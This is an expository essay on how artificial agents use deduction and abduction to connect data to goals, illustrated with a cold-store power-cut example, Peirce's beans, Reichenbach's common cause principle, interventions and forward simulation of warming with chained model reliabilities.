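# Deductive and abductive reasoning in artificial agents: predicting outcomes and reconstructing common causes

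## Two ways a datum can bear on a goal

An artificial agent, such as a robot or a program that controls a building, can use two forms of inference, deduction and abduction, to work out what a piece of information means for its goals. In deduction, the agent derives what must follow from what it takes to be true. In abduction, it infers a hypothesis, usually about a cause, that would explain an observation. Logicians and philosophers of science studied both long before such agents existed. Researchers in artificial intelligence later applied them to prediction, diagnosis and planning, and some now use the pair to explain how an event comes to matter to a machine.

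A datum can bear on a goal through the consequences of what it reports. Suppose an agent runs a cold store, must keep the temperature at or below 5 °C, and receives a message that the compressor has stopped. The agent knows that a stopped compressor removes no heat and that a store without cooling warms up. If the store is at 3 °C and warms by one degree an hour, the agent can work out that it has two hours before the temperature passes the limit.

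Now suppose that nobody has reported anything about the compressor and the thermometer still shows 3 °C, but a message says that the office wall clock, which runs off the mains, has stopped. The stopped clock has no effect on the temperature, so an agent that considered only its consequences might ignore the message. But a power cut would stop both the clock and the compressor. An agent that considers this possible cause can act before the thermometer reading changes, though it may be wrong, because clocks also stop when they wear out or their plugs come loose.

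*Meaning Generation in Autonomous Grounded Systems* (Talevi, 2023), a master's thesis on how a machine could work out what events mean to it, gives definitions that fit the example. An agent is a controller joined to a body, with sensors that bring data in and actuators that carry out commands. A datum is anything the agent can represent and reason about, whether an event, a sensor reading or the result of its own earlier reasoning. A goal is a state the agent should reach or, if the goal is negative, a state it should avoid, such as a store at 8 °C.

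The agent must contain a representation of the goal that it can inspect. An ordinary thermostat switches a compressor on when the temperature rises, but it has no representation of the goal of keeping the store cold, though an onlooker may credit it with that goal. It therefore cannot relate a stopped clock to the goal. Talevi makes the same point with Braitenberg vehicles, simple machines whose sensors drive their wheels directly, so that they chase things or flee from them without storing a goal.

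A chain of models connects a datum to a goal. A model is a stored relation with a cause on its left side and an effect on its right, such as "mains off" and "compressor off". The agent can read it forward, to predict the effect, or backward, to propose a cause for an effect it has observed. Every real agent is bounded, meaning that it has too little time, memory and knowledge to examine every inference open to it. So even if the agent has all the models that connect the clock to the store in memory, it may run out of time before its search finds the connection.

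### Peirce's beans

Charles Sanders Peirce, the American logician who coined the word "abduction", explained the difference between the kinds of inference using three statements about a bag of beans: a rule (all the beans in this bag are white), a case (these beans came from this bag), and a result (these beans are white). Each kind of inference takes two of the statements as premises and concludes the third.

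Deduction derives a result from a rule and a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and these beans came from the bag, then these beans are white, and no later information can change that while both premises hold. Deduction guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the premises, so someone who is wrong about the bag can validly reach a false conclusion.

Induction infers a rule from a case and a result. For example, if these beans came from the bag and they are white, induction concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. A single black bean in the bag would refute that rule. An agent obtains a model this way when it has seen the compressor stop in each of five power cuts and concludes that a power cut always stops it.

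Abduction infers the case from the rule and the result. If all the beans in a bag are white and we find some white beans, we might infer that they came from that bag. This conclusion can be false, because other bags may also hold white beans. In the cold store, a stopped mains clock and the rule that power cuts stop mains clocks suggest a power cut, but both premises can be true even if the power never failed.

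New information can also defeat an abductive inference without making any of its premises false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) gives the example of Tim and Harry, who ended their friendship after a terrible row but are later seen jogging together. The natural explanation is that they have made up. That explanation is no longer convincing if we learn that they are former business partners with money matters still to settle, although we remain just as certain of the row and the jog. The boundary between abduction and induction is less sharp than the bean example suggests. Someone who has seen many elephants, all of them grey, may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain the observations, and the encyclopedia counts this as abduction. On its account, abductive inferences appeal to explanation, whereas inductive ones appeal only to observed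 frequencies.

Agents make many of their predictions by simulation. The agent sets its variables to their present values, applies its models, moves forward a step and applies them again. *About Understanding* (Thórisson, Kremelberg and colleagues, 2016) treats simulating the implications of a starting state as the same thing as computing deductions from it. That is right as long as the premises are clear. If the store is at 3 °C now, and if it warms by a degree an hour without cooling, then it will be at 5 °C in two hours. The conclusion follows with certainty from the premises, but the premises themselves may be far from certain.

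A prediction also depends on the premise that nothing else happens to change the outcome, which is easy to leave out. Shanahan's *The Event Calculus Explained*, a tutorial on a logic for reasoning about actions and their effects, considers a person whom eating makes happy and who eats at noon. It concludes that this person is happy at five past twelve. A footnote adds that this holds if nothing upsetting happens in between, which the event calculus assumes by default. The forecast for the cold store needs the same assumption, since a delivery crew might prop the door open or a standby generator might start. Once this premise is included, the inference is deductive, and all the uncertainty is in the agent's assumptions. Thórisson and Talevi (2024), in *A Theory of Foundational Meaning Generation in Autonomous Systems, Natural and Artificial*, go further and decline to call any model of the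 physical world true. A model can be useful and reliable, but it may always turn out to be wrong. A simulated outcome is therefore certain only relative to the models and the starting state.

### From the clock to the power cut, and on to the store

The stopped clock bears on the agent's goal through two inferences. The agent first reasons backward from the clock to a power cut, which is abduction. It then reasons forward from the power cut to the stopped compressor and the warming store, which is deduction. If it stopped at the power cut, it would have diagnosed the clock correctly but would not know that the stock was in danger. It also needs the abduction, because without a guess at the cause it would have nothing to deduce from.

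Any doubt about the backward step also applies to the conclusion. The reasoning from power cut to warm store may be sound, but it starts from a guess. If the plug has just come loose, the compressor is running and the store is fine.

An extension of Peirce's bean example follows the same pattern. In notes on Peirce in *deduction, induction, abduction*, Corfield starts from the guess that some white beans came from a certain bag and adds that all the beans in that bag are large. If the guess is right, these beans should be large too, so checking their size tests the guess. In the cold store, a power cut should have put out the office lights, so the agent can test that guess by checking them. It can also infer what a power cut would do to the compressor, and so learn how the guess, if true, would affect what it cares about. Both inferences are of the same kind, but the first predicts something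 the agent can easily observe and the second predicts something it cares about.

In AI, the two-step pattern dates back to at least 1994, when Boutilier's *An Event-Based Abductive Model of Update* used it to describe how an agent should revise its beliefs when the world changes. A warehouse agent expects several trucks, and truck A has not arrived. Snow on Route 1 would explain the delay, and so would a breakdown. If snow is more plausible, the agent adopts that explanation and predicts that trucks B and D, which use the same road, will also be late, which matters for staffing and scheduling. Truck A's delay does not cause the others, just as the clock does not affect the compressor. If B then arrives on time, snow is no longer plausible and the agent drops its prediction about D.

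Boutilier also formalized the procedure. The agent's beliefs leave open a set of possible worlds, each a complete way things might be. An event *e* turns a world *w* into one of the outcomes in a set *e*(*w*), and in each world the agent ranks events by plausibility. To explain an observation in *w*, the agent picks the most plausible events that have at least one outcome in which the observation holds. It does this for every world it has not ruled out and collects those events' outcomes in which the observation holds. It then believes whatever is true in all the collected outcomes, which also gives it the prediction.

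The best explanation of an observation can differ between the worlds an agent considers possible. In Boutilier's example, a database records that Fred earns $40,000 but not whether he works in Purchasing or Finance. His salary then rises to $50,000. In Purchasing, the most likely cause is a raise without a promotion, but in Finance a raise that large usually comes with a promotion. The agent therefore believes that Fred was promoted if he works in Finance and kept his old grade if he works in Purchasing.

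### What a datum means to an agent

Thórisson and colleagues in Reykjavik took up a broader question than Boutilier's, namely what makes a datum meaningful to a machine. In 2016 they argued that a datum has meaning only for some agent, in some situation, with some goal at stake. For example, the announcement that a departure gate has closed means something different to a traveller who has passed through it than to one who has not. If the next flight leaves in a week, the traveller who missed the gate loses half of a two-week holiday.

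They defined the implications of a datum as the deductions an agent can compute from it, and its meaning as those implications that are relevant to the agent's goals. With the time indices left out, the definition of implications reads

Impl(*d*, *A*) = *D*(*d*, *S*, *K*, *G*)

where *d* is the datum, *A* the agent, *S* its situation, *K* its knowledge, *G* its goals and *D* the deductions. Elsewhere in the paper they mention that the computation relies on deduction "among other processes", but deduction is the only one in the formula. For the stopped compressor the formula gives the right answer. For the stopped clock it gives the late lunch.

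A defender of the formula could add a rule that a stopped clock indicates a power cut, letting the agent deduce its way from the clock to the store, but that rule is false whenever a plug comes loose. The agent would also need a similar rule for every other appliance in the building, although its causal models already contain the information. *Prediction Is Deduction but Explanation Is Abduction* (Shanahan, 1989) argues for stating every causal law in one form, effect if cause, and using the same laws for both tasks: deduction to predict and abduction to explain. This approach seems better, since the agent knows which of its conclusions it derived and which it merely supposed.

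Talevi's 2023 thesis added the backward direction to the account of meaning. Talevi argued that meaning involves identifying causes as well as making predictions, because a common cause may influence both a datum and a goal. The response needed can depend on the cause. A forest fire has to be put out whether lightning or an arsonist started it, but only arson calls for an investigation and an arrest.

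The thesis's formal definition fits this idea less well than its informal discussion does. Talevi defines an implication as a chain of causal relations between the datum and a goal. Deduction, induction and analogy build the chain forward from the datum, abduction builds it backward from the goal, and the two halves may meet in the middle. In the clock example, the agent can work backward from a warm store to the stopped compressor and then to the power cut, but working forward from the stopped clock leads to nothing useful. The halves do not meet because the clock and compressor are on separate causal branches from the power cut. The agent has to reason backward from the clock to the power cut, then forward to the compressor. Talevi's informal discussion allows for this, since both kinds of reasoning can start from either the datum or the goal, but anyone implementing the formal definition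 exactly would have to add this case. The thesis also does not cover inventing new hypotheses, so the agent's models must already include the power cut.

In 2024 Thórisson and Talevi placed both directions inside a process that ends in a plan. Again without the time indices, they write the meaning *M* of a piece of information *I* as

*M*(*I*) = *Pr*(*I*, *σ*, *K*) → *G* → *Pl*

where *σ* is the situation as the agent models it, *K* its relevant knowledge, *Pr* its predictions, *G* the goals it creates or changes in their light, and *Pl* the resulting plans. "Prediction" has a wide sense here, for Thórisson and Talevi describe it as a process that carries out abduction as well as deduction. For the cold store, *Pr* would contain the supposed power cut along with the forecast that the store will pass 5 °C in two hours or less. From this the agent forms a new goal, perhaps to restore cooling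 within the hour, and then a plan, perhaps to start the generator.

The 2024 account sets stricter requirements for an agent than the earlier ones did. An agent that foresaw the warm store but formed no goal or plan would have produced only part of the meaning. Thórisson and Talevi also require that the agent can trace the information to its top-level goals through an unbroken chain of causal models. They count a chain as broken if any model in it falls below a minimum reliability. In the clock's case, the step back to the power cut is the most likely to fail. The equation does not specify when, within *Pr*, the agent should look for a cause and when it should simply run its models forward.

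### Three uses of the word "abduction"

These accounts are hard to compare partly because they, like the wider literature, use "abduction" for different activities. Peirce mostly meant forming explanatory hypotheses. In his schema, the first premise is that we observe a surprising fact, and the second is that this fact would be a matter of course if a certain hypothesis were true. The conclusion is that there is reason to suspect the hypothesis is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* reports Harry Frankfurt's 1958 objection that the schema cannot describe how anyone comes up with a new idea, because the hypothesis already appears in the second premise and the reasoner must have thought of it beforehand. The schema fits better as a filter that picks out hypotheses worth testing, but Frankfurt was dissatisfied with that reading too, because infinitely many hypotheses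 may account for any given fact.

Most philosophers today use "abduction" to mean accepting an explanation, and also call this inference to the best explanation. The textbook rule is to take the evidence and a set of candidate explanations and infer that the best candidate is true. Bas van Fraassen objects that the best candidate may be only the best of a bad lot, since the set may not include the true explanation. Peirce described walking from a Turkish port and meeting a man on horseback with four riders holding a canopy over him. He took the man for the governor of the province because he could think of no one else who would receive such an honour. This inference was only as good as his knowledge of Turkish dignitaries. Likewise, an agent that does not know that plugs can come loose will settle on the power cut, however carefully it ranks its candidates.

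Computer scientists also use "abduction" for reasoning from a goal back to an action. Shanahan's tutorial traces this use to the event calculus, which relates what happens, what actions do and what is true at each time. Working out what is true from what happens and what actions do is deduction. If the reasoner instead knows what actions do and what is true, working out what happened is abduction, and Shanahan lists planning, explanation and some kinds of diagnosis under that heading. These tasks are formally alike because in each the reasoner looks for events that would make some statement true. In the cold store, the agent can reason from the stopped clock back to a power cut, or from the goal of keeping the store cold back to a running compressor and then to starting the generator.

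Despite this likeness, an agent has to choose explanations and plans by different standards. Only one account of a past event is right, whereas a plan can be any sequence of actions that achieves what the agent wants at acceptable cost. If the generator and a delivery of ice would both save the stock, the agent can choose the cheaper one, but it can't use cost to choose between a power cut and a loose plug as the explanation.

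Talevi uses "abduction" both for explanation, as in the white beans example, and for the search from goal variables back to variables the agent can manipulate. In AERA, the experimental system that Thórisson and colleagues described in 2016, the word means chaining backward to a plan. Calling this backward search "planning" and keeping "abduction" for explanation is less confusing.

Even then, the word "abduction" covers two tasks. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey of research on language models, finds no shared, rigorous definition of abduction in the field. It notes that one earlier survey rated abduction the easiest of the main types of reasoning for these models, while another assessment found that they often struggle with it. It proposes treating abduction as generation, in which the reasoner produces candidate explanations, followed by selection, in which it evaluates them. *Abductive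 Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and identifies selection with inference to the best explanation. In the cold store example, a test of selection would give the agent a list that already included "power cut", so an agent could pass every time without ever thinking of a power cut when the clock stopped.

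## Telling a cause from another effect of the same cause

An agent that has watched the cold store through several power cuts has seen the office clock and the compressor stop together every time. It could record this as a model with "clock stopped" on the left and "compressor stopped" on the right, and the model would predict well. But if the agent used the model backward to plan how to run the compressor, it would try restarting the clock, which would have no effect on the compressor. To avoid such plans, the agent has to know which of its models lead from a cause to an effect and which only connect two effects of the same cause.

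### What a model needs in order to run both ways

A rule such as "mains off, so compressor off" works in either direction as it stands, but most useful models also involve quantities and times. *Replicode* (Nivel and Thórisson, 2013) describes a programming language for building agents such as AERA. Each model in the language contains a cause, an effect and two sets of formulas called guards. The forward guards compute the details of the effect from those of the cause, and the backward guards do the reverse.

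One example is a command that lifts a robot's hand. To predict the result, the agent adds the distance in the command to the hand's old position, and expects the hand to get there one sampling period after the command. To work backward from a goal, it subtracts the present position from the desired one to get the distance, and subtracts one sampling period from the deadline to get the time to issue the command. *ABA Argument Graphs with Constraints* (Thompson and Thórisson, 2024) expresses the distance part as a single constraint, final position = initial position + distance, which the program can solve for whichever quantity is missing. If the hand is at 25 and the goal is 35, it finds a distance of 10.

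The lifting model also has a precondition, since the agent can't compute a distance without knowing where the hand is. In Replicode, a second model supplies this precondition. A model can also block another by predicting that it will fail in certain circumstances. Each model has a success rate, which is the fraction of its predictions that came true. If the rate falls below a threshold, the agent stops using the model but keeps checking its predictions in case it improves. If the model still does badly, the agent deletes it.

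This success rate suits prediction better than explanation. When a Replicode agent observes an effect, it can assume the cause, with a confidence equal to the model's success rate times the agent's confidence in the observation. But how often a cause produces an effect can be very different from how often the effect comes from that cause. A power cut may stop the clock every time, even if it usually stops because of a loose plug. To explain an effect, an agent therefore also needs to know how common the cause is and how often the effect occurs without it, both of which Bayes' rule uses to weigh rival causes.

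### Four models that predict equally well

Thórisson and Talbot (2018), in *Abduction, Deduction & Causal-Relational Models*, argue that an agent can find out which of its models are causal by using all of them for both prediction and action. In their test case, a cause α has two effects, β and γ. The agent sees α first and then β and γ together. Four models fit everything it sees:

- β ⇒ γ
- γ ⇒ β
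- α ⇒ β
- α ⇒ γ

In the cold store, α could be a power cut, β the stopped clock and γ the stopped compressor. If we suppose for now that nothing else ever stops the clock or the compressor, the right side of each model occurs whenever the left side does, so no model's prediction is ever wrong. The agent could even cover all three variables with α ⇒ β and β ⇒ γ, which would predict just as well as α ⇒ β and α ⇒ γ.

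The models lead to different actions when the agent wants to remove γ. If it reads β ⇒ γ backward, it will remove β, and γ will still be there. It has to remove α, and only α ⇒ γ leads it to do so. Thórisson and Talbot conclude that if the agent uses all four models for both purposes, it will delete the two that connect β and γ "due to their incorrect predictions".

The agent has to intervene to produce these incorrect predictions, because in this example β and γ always occur together when it leaves things alone. If it unplugs the clock and the compressor keeps running, then β ⇒ γ has made a wrong prediction. The agent also needs a way to change β without changing α. If it can stop the clock only by throwing the main switch, the compressor will stop too, and the misleading model's prediction will be correct again.

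Even a good experiment may not be enough if the agent judges models by their overall success rate. If it has watched 99 power cuts and unplugged the clock once, the model that predicts the compressor's state from the clock's has a success rate of 99%, which most thresholds would accept. Replicode partly solves this by resetting the record of any model that has succeeded often enough, so that a few new failures can take it out of use. However, it never deletes such a model, because Nivel and Thórisson take its failures as a sign that circumstances have changed. Once the agent stops unplugging the clock, the model will predict correctly again and may come back into use. A better solution is to add a model that blocks this one whenever the agent itself has stopped the clock, which Replicode's blocking mechanism seems able to support.

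In Thórisson and Talbot's other example, a circuit has a light and two buttons. Button A toggles the light, and button B does nothing. The agent watches someone press both buttons at once, many times. It already knows that buttons can turn on lights and that lights don't make people press buttons, so it doesn't have to work out the direction of causation. But it can form three models of how to turn on the light when it is off, all of which fit what it has seen: press A, press B, or press both.

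If the agent just wants the light on, Thórisson and Talbot recommend pressing both buttons, since its observations best support that action. This is sensible, but an agent that always presses both will never discover that B does nothing. The two-button model will predict correctly and achieve the goal every time, so it will pass both of their tests despite including a useless button. To find out whether B matters, the agent has to press the buttons separately. If the light stays off when it presses B alone, B is not sufficient, and if the light comes on when it presses A alone, B is not necessary. Using models for both prediction and action therefore removes a false one only when the agent takes an action for which its models predict different outcomes.

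### Reichenbach's principle and the barometer

Agents cannot always experiment, and sometimes the statistics of what they have watched are informative enough. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed a connection between statistics and causes in *The Direction of Time*, which came out in 1956, after his death. Two events *A* and *B* are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would if they were independent, that is, if P(*A* and *B*) > P(*A*)P(*B*). According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, *A* then causes *B*, or *B* causes *A*, or an earlier event *C* causes both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach’s Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives four conditions for such a *C*, where the vertical bar means "given":

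- P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) P(*B* | *C*)
- P(*A* and *B* | not *C*) = P(*A* | not *C*) P(*B* | not *C*)
- P(*A* | *C*) > P(*A* | not *C*)
- P(*B* | *C*) > P(*B* | not *C*)

The inequalities mean that *C* makes each effect more likely. The equalities mean that once we know whether *C* happened, learning about *A* gives us no further information about *B*. Reichenbach said that *C* "screens off" *A* from *B*. The correlation between *A* and *B* follows mathematically from the four conditions, which is why *C* can explain it.

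The standard example is a barometer, which falls before storms because low air pressure causes both. Suppose the pressure is low on one day in ten. The needle falls on 90% of low-pressure days and 10% of other days, and so do storms, with no further connection between the two. The probability of a storm on any given day is

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18

and the needle falls with the same probability. Both happen on the same day with probability

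0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.09

which is almost three times the 0.03 or so that we would expect if they were independent. An agent that sees the needle fall should therefore raise its probability of a storm from 0.18 to 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.50. But if it already knows that the pressure is low, the probability is 0.9 whether the needle falls or not.

Here, unlike in Thórisson and Talbot's case, an agent that only watches can get evidence that the needle doesn't cause storms, because the needle doesn't always fall before a storm. The agent can compare low-pressure days when the needle fell with those when it stuck, and it will find storms equally common on both.

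This evidence alone doesn't settle the structure. Pressure would also screen off the needle from the storm if the needle changed the pressure, which then brought the storm, or if the storm changed the pressure, which then moved the needle. Knowing that the pressure drops first rules out both chains. A different pattern is more informative. If two variables are independent overall but become correlated once we hold a third fixed, and no other variables are involved, then both of them cause the third. Programs that infer causal structure from data look for this pattern.

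According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, some common causes fail the conditions, and some things that meet them are not common causes. The middle link of a causal chain, for example, can meet all four. A common cause can fail them if its two effects share a second cause, which keeps them correlated after the agent has allowed for the first. It can also fail them if the agent's records are too coarse. An agent might record pressure only as "low" or "normal", for example. Extremely low pressure may make both a drop in the needle and a storm more likely than slightly low pressure would, so the two will remain correlated among the "low" days. An agent that finds a leftover correlation should therefore consider measuring the cause more finely, or looking for another one, before it rejects the explanation.

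The principle also concerns general patterns, so the agent can't learn from it what happened on a particular day. In Reichenbach's example, the leading man and leading lady of a touring theatre company tend to fall ill on the same nights because they eat at the same restaurants. With the encyclopedia's figures, when both are ill there is about an 88% chance that they ate tainted food. On the other nights when both are ill, they fell ill without eating tainted food, even though tainted food is the common cause behind the correlation.

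### Watching the needle and pushing it

Now suppose the agent pushes the needle down itself. The probability of a storm stays at 0.18. The push has replaced the air pressure as the cause of the needle's position, so the position no longer carries any information about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes do(*x*) for setting a variable to a value, as opposed to observing that it has that value. In this notation,

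P(storm | needle falls) = 0.50

P(storm | do(needle falls)) = 0.18

An agent should use the first figure to predict and the second to decide whether to push the needle.

Pushing the needle is a poor test, however, if the agent decides when to push by looking at the air pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who chooses where to set a barometer's dial in this way. If an agent pushed the needle down on every low-pressure day and on no others, storms would follow 90% of its pushes, and it might conclude that pushing needles causes storms. Agents can easily make this mistake because they normally act in response to what they perceive.

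Woodward and Hitchcock, whose work the encyclopedia summarizes, require four things of an intervention on *X* meant to show whether *X* causes *Y*. It must take complete control of *X*, so that the usual causes of *X* no longer affect it. It must not affect *Y* by any route other than *X*, as when patients recover because they expect a pill to work, although the drug in it does nothing. Its own causes must not influence *Y* by another route. And it must leave the other causes of *Y* as they were. If the agent decides at random when to push the needle, the air pressure can't influence its decision, but randomizing won't help if the push itself has side effects.

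Suppose the agent has done a proper experiment and deletes the model from needle to storm. It has lost a useful sign, especially if it has no other way to measure pressure. Fortunately, it can recover the sign from its causal models by reasoning from the needle back to the pressure and then forward to the storm, just as it reasoned from the clock to the power cut and on to the compressor. When the needle falls, the probability that the pressure is low is (0.1 × 0.9) / 0.18 = 0.5. The probability of a storm is therefore

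0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

which is exactly what the deleted model would have given. The second term matters, because storms sometimes occur when the pressure is normal.

The backward step must also use the right probability. If the agent multiplied success rates, as Replicode does with its confidence values, it would assume low pressure with confidence 0.9 and predict a storm with confidence 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Nivel and Thórisson point out that these values are not probabilities, and an agent that treated them as probabilities would greatly overestimate the chance of a storm.

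The two-step route also handles interventions correctly. If the agent knows that it pushed the needle, the push explains the needle's position and the agent has no reason to infer low pressure, so its forecast stays at 0.18. For this to work, the agent has to record its own actions among the possible causes of what it sees. An agent that is short of time might reasonably keep the direct model as a shortcut, provided it marks the model as good only for prediction and never plans with it.

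### Why a causal equation does not simply turn around

The same distinction applies to structural equations, which describe how the variables on the right determine the one on the left. Talevi gives an example that amounts to

*y* = 5*x* + *u*

where *u* stands for influences from outside the model. If *u* is 1 and *x* is 2, then *y* is 11. In ordinary algebra we can rearrange the equation to *x* = (*y* − *u*) / 5, and an agent that observes *y* = 11 can use this to work out that *x* is 2. But if the agent forces *y* up to 21, *x* does not become 4. It stays at 2, because *y* no longer depends on it.

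The rearranged equation is still useful for planning. If the agent wants *y* to be 21, it can calculate that it should set the cause, *x*, to 4, just as the robot calculated how far to move its hand. But the rearranged equation does not predict what happens to *x* when something else sets *y*.

Equations can also fit the same observations while making different causal claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with general coefficients. With numbers filled in, one of its systems could be

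*Y* = 2*X* + *U*

*Z* = *X* + 3*Y* + *V*

Substituting the first equation into the second gives *Z* = 7*X* + *W*, where *W* is 3*U* + *V*. An agent could keep the equation for *Y* and use this new one for *Z*, and the new system would fit the data as well as the original. But if the agent raises *Y* by one unit and leaves *X* alone, the original system implies that *Z* rises by 3, while the new one implies that *Z* doesn't change.

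In the new system, the unmeasured influence *U* is a hidden common cause of *Y* and *Z*. If the agent can't rule out such an influence, it can change *Y* to find out whether *Y* causes *Z* or is just another effect of the same causes, which it couldn't learn by watching *X*, *Y* and *Z* for longer.

### Correlations without a common cause

Two things can be correlated even though neither causes the other and they have no common cause. Talevi lists selection bias, trends over time and chance as possible reasons. An agent that overlooks these may waste time searching for a cause that doesn't exist.

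Selection can create a correlation when two independent things both affect which cases the agent records. Suppose the compressor has a fault in 10% of hours, someone leaves the store's door open in 10% of hours, and the two are unrelated. An alarm sounds if either happens, and the agent logs only the hours with an alarm. Every logged hour with the door shut has a compressor fault, because nothing else could have set off the alarm, but only 10% of those with the door open have one. The agent might conclude that open doors protect compressors. To check for this, it should find out how its cases were selected, then collect some without that filter and see whether the correlation disappears.

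The philosopher Elliott Sober used trends in a well-known objection to Reichenbach's principle. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London have both risen over the past few centuries, so years with high seas tend to be years with expensive bread, but there is no reason to think the two have a common cause. Defenders of the principle reply that it concerns probabilities, and that these data don't reveal any. Each year's sea level is close to the previous year's, so the yearly figures are not independent samples from a stable distribution.

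The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that this reply might also exclude the theatre company and many of the principle's other standard examples, because an actor who is ill today is also more likely to be ill tomorrow.

An agent can compare changes instead of levels. If bread prices don't rise faster than usual in years when sea level does, the correlation between the levels is weak evidence of any connection. But comparing changes can hide a real long-run relationship, so statisticians also test for cointegration, meaning that some combination of two drifting series remains stable. *The analysis of nonstationary time series using regression, correlation and cointegration* (Johansen, 2010) applies this approach to annual temperature and sea level, where a causal connection is much more plausible.

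Chance can also produce strong correlations. Talevi mentions a correlation of 0.66 between the number of films Nicolas Cage releases in a year and the number of people who drown in swimming pools, and suggests that a hidden common cause may be responsible. Chance seems more likely, since anyone who compares enough yearly figures will find some that happen to match. An agent that monitors 100 variables has 4,950 pairs to compare. If the variables are all unrelated and the agent accepts any correlation strong enough to arise by chance only 1% of the time, it will accept about 50. It should therefore require stronger evidence when it compares many pairs, and test any correlations it finds on new data.

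These checks are important because an agent can always imagine a hidden common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* reports a mathematical proof that any correlation in a classical probability model has a common cause meeting Reichenbach's conditions in some larger model. If we required only those four conditions, no correlation could refute the principle. But the proof doesn't show that the extra causes are real, so an agent's ability to think of a common cause for the bread and the sea is not evidence that one exists.

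Quantum mechanics provides the most disputed exceptions. Physicists can entangle pairs of particles and measure the two particles in each pair so far apart that no light-speed signal could pass between the measurements, yet the results are correlated. Researchers have proved that no common cause can explain these correlations under two strong assumptions. One is that, given the common cause, the result on one side doesn't depend on which measurement the experimenter chooses on the other. The other is that the common causes are independent of the experimenters' choices. Under weaker versions of these assumptions, common causes remain possible.

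Since the strong assumptions concern causes that nobody has observed, the encyclopedia concludes that the experiments don't refute the principle on empirical grounds alone. An agent can recognize this exception from what it is measuring. If it works with entangled particles, it should not assume that a correlation has an ordinary common cause. An agent that looks after a cold store can ignore the problem.

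## Predicting what follows from a datum

Once an agent knows which of its models run from cause to effect, it can use them to predict what follows from a datum. The message that the compressor has stopped is a simple case because the agent is told the cause and doesn't have to guess it.

### Running the cold store forward

The agent first sets the initial state by giving a value to every variable its models need. It reads 3 °C from the thermometer in the store and 25 °C from one outside. It can't measure how well the walls keep heat out, so it must estimate this from earlier power cuts. The readings may also be wrong. Thórisson and colleagues give the example of a display that might show either 880 or 830.

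Next, the agent picks the models whose left side matches the current state and whose preconditions hold. The most important one here predicts that a store without cooling warms towards the temperature outside. Thórisson and Talbot point out that an experienced agent will often have several relevant models for the same state, so it needs a way to decide which to trust. A sensible choice is the model with the best record in similar conditions.

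The agent then applies the models one step at a time. The store warms faster the colder it is compared with the outside air:

rate of warming = (25 − *T*) / *τ*

where *T* is the temperature of the stock and *τ*, the time constant, measures how slowly heat gets in. If *τ* is 20 hours and the agent moves forward half an hour at a time, each step is

new *T* = *T* + 0.5 × (25 − *T*) / 20

The first step adds 0.55 °C and gives 3.55 °C. The next three give 4.09, 4.61 and 5.12 °C.

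The agent should compare the predicted state with its goals after every step, because checking only the final state would miss a store that warms to 6 °C, above its 5 °C limit, and then cools again. Here the predicted temperature passes 5 °C between the third and fourth steps, so the agent has between an hour and a half and two hours to act.

This equation also has an exact solution, *T* = 25 − 22*e*^(−*t*/20), which reaches 5 °C after 20 × ln(22/20), or about 1.9 hours. The half-hour steps slightly overestimate the temperature because each uses the warming rate at its start, and warming slows as the gap closes. At two hours they give 5.12 °C, while the exact solution gives 5.09 °C.

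That error matters much less than the agent's uncertainty about the walls. The deadline is proportional to the time constant, so it is 1.4 hours if *τ* is 15 hours and 2.4 hours if *τ* is 25. If the thermometer reads low and the stock is really at 3.5 °C, the deadline is again about 1.4 hours, even with *τ* at 20. An agent that would lose far more by starting the generator too late than too early should plan for the shorter time.

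The agent also has to decide when to stop predicting. If its only goal is to stay below 5 °C, it can stop at the fourth step. If it must also know when the store will reach 8 °C, it has to continue to about 5.2 hours. It can stop earlier if the state has settled, the forecast has become too uncertain to guide a choice, or no further result would change what it does.

Any rule for when an agent stops deducing can miss important consequences. Thórisson and colleagues observe that a complex environment allows endless deductions, so a real agent has to limit how many it starts and how far it follows them. But it can't tell whether a deduction matters to its goals before making it, so deciding which predictions to compute is a separate problem. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) adds that a forecast that is reliable over a short horizon doesn't make a decision safe if the consequences come later.

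The same procedure can answer what-if questions. If the agent adds "generator starts after one hour" to the run, the predicted temperature peaks at about 4.1 °C and the stock is safe. Talevi describes a cycle in which the agent retrieves a model, applies it, acts and monitors the result. Monitoring lets the agent correct its estimates. If the thermometer shows 3.7 °C after half an hour instead of 3.55 °C, the agent can work out that *τ* is nearer 15.5 hours and that only about an hour remains.

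### Why long chains are weak

Most chains are longer than this one. A power cut stops the compressor, a stopped compressor removes no heat, a store without cooling warms up, warm stock spoils, and spoiled stock means lost orders. That makes five models. Talevi uses a rule that Nivel, Thórisson and others published in 2015 to work out how much confidence the agent should have at the end. It gives each model a reliability,

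reliability = successful predictions / (all predictions + 1)

and multiplies the likelihood of the model's input by this figure to get the likelihood of its output. Nine successes in nine trials give 9/10, or 0.9. Five such models in a row give 0.9⁵, or 0.59, even though the agent has never seen any of them fail.

The extra 1 in the denominator keeps a model with a short record from looking certain. One success in one trial gives 0.5, while 99 successes in 99 trials give 0.99. But an untested model gets a reliability of zero, which rules out every conclusion that depends on that model. Laplace's rule of succession, (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), avoids this by starting an untested model at 0.5.

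Multiplying the figures assumes that each model is as reliable as usual in the cases where the earlier ones held. If that assumption is wrong, the product can be too low or too high. If all five models fail on the same 10% of occasions, perhaps because a standby generator takes over, the whole chain holds 90% of the time. If no two models fail on the same occasion, it holds only 50% of the time. An agent that knows only the five separate reliabilities can't narrow the figure beyond this range of 50% to 90%.

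The assumption is false when the agent applies one model repeatedly. If the warming model has a reliability of 0.9, a two-hour forecast gets a confidence of 0.66 when made in four half-hour steps, but 0.43 when made in eight quarter-hour steps. The agent's confidence shouldn't depend on the length of the steps, so it would do better to record how often two-hour forecasts come true.

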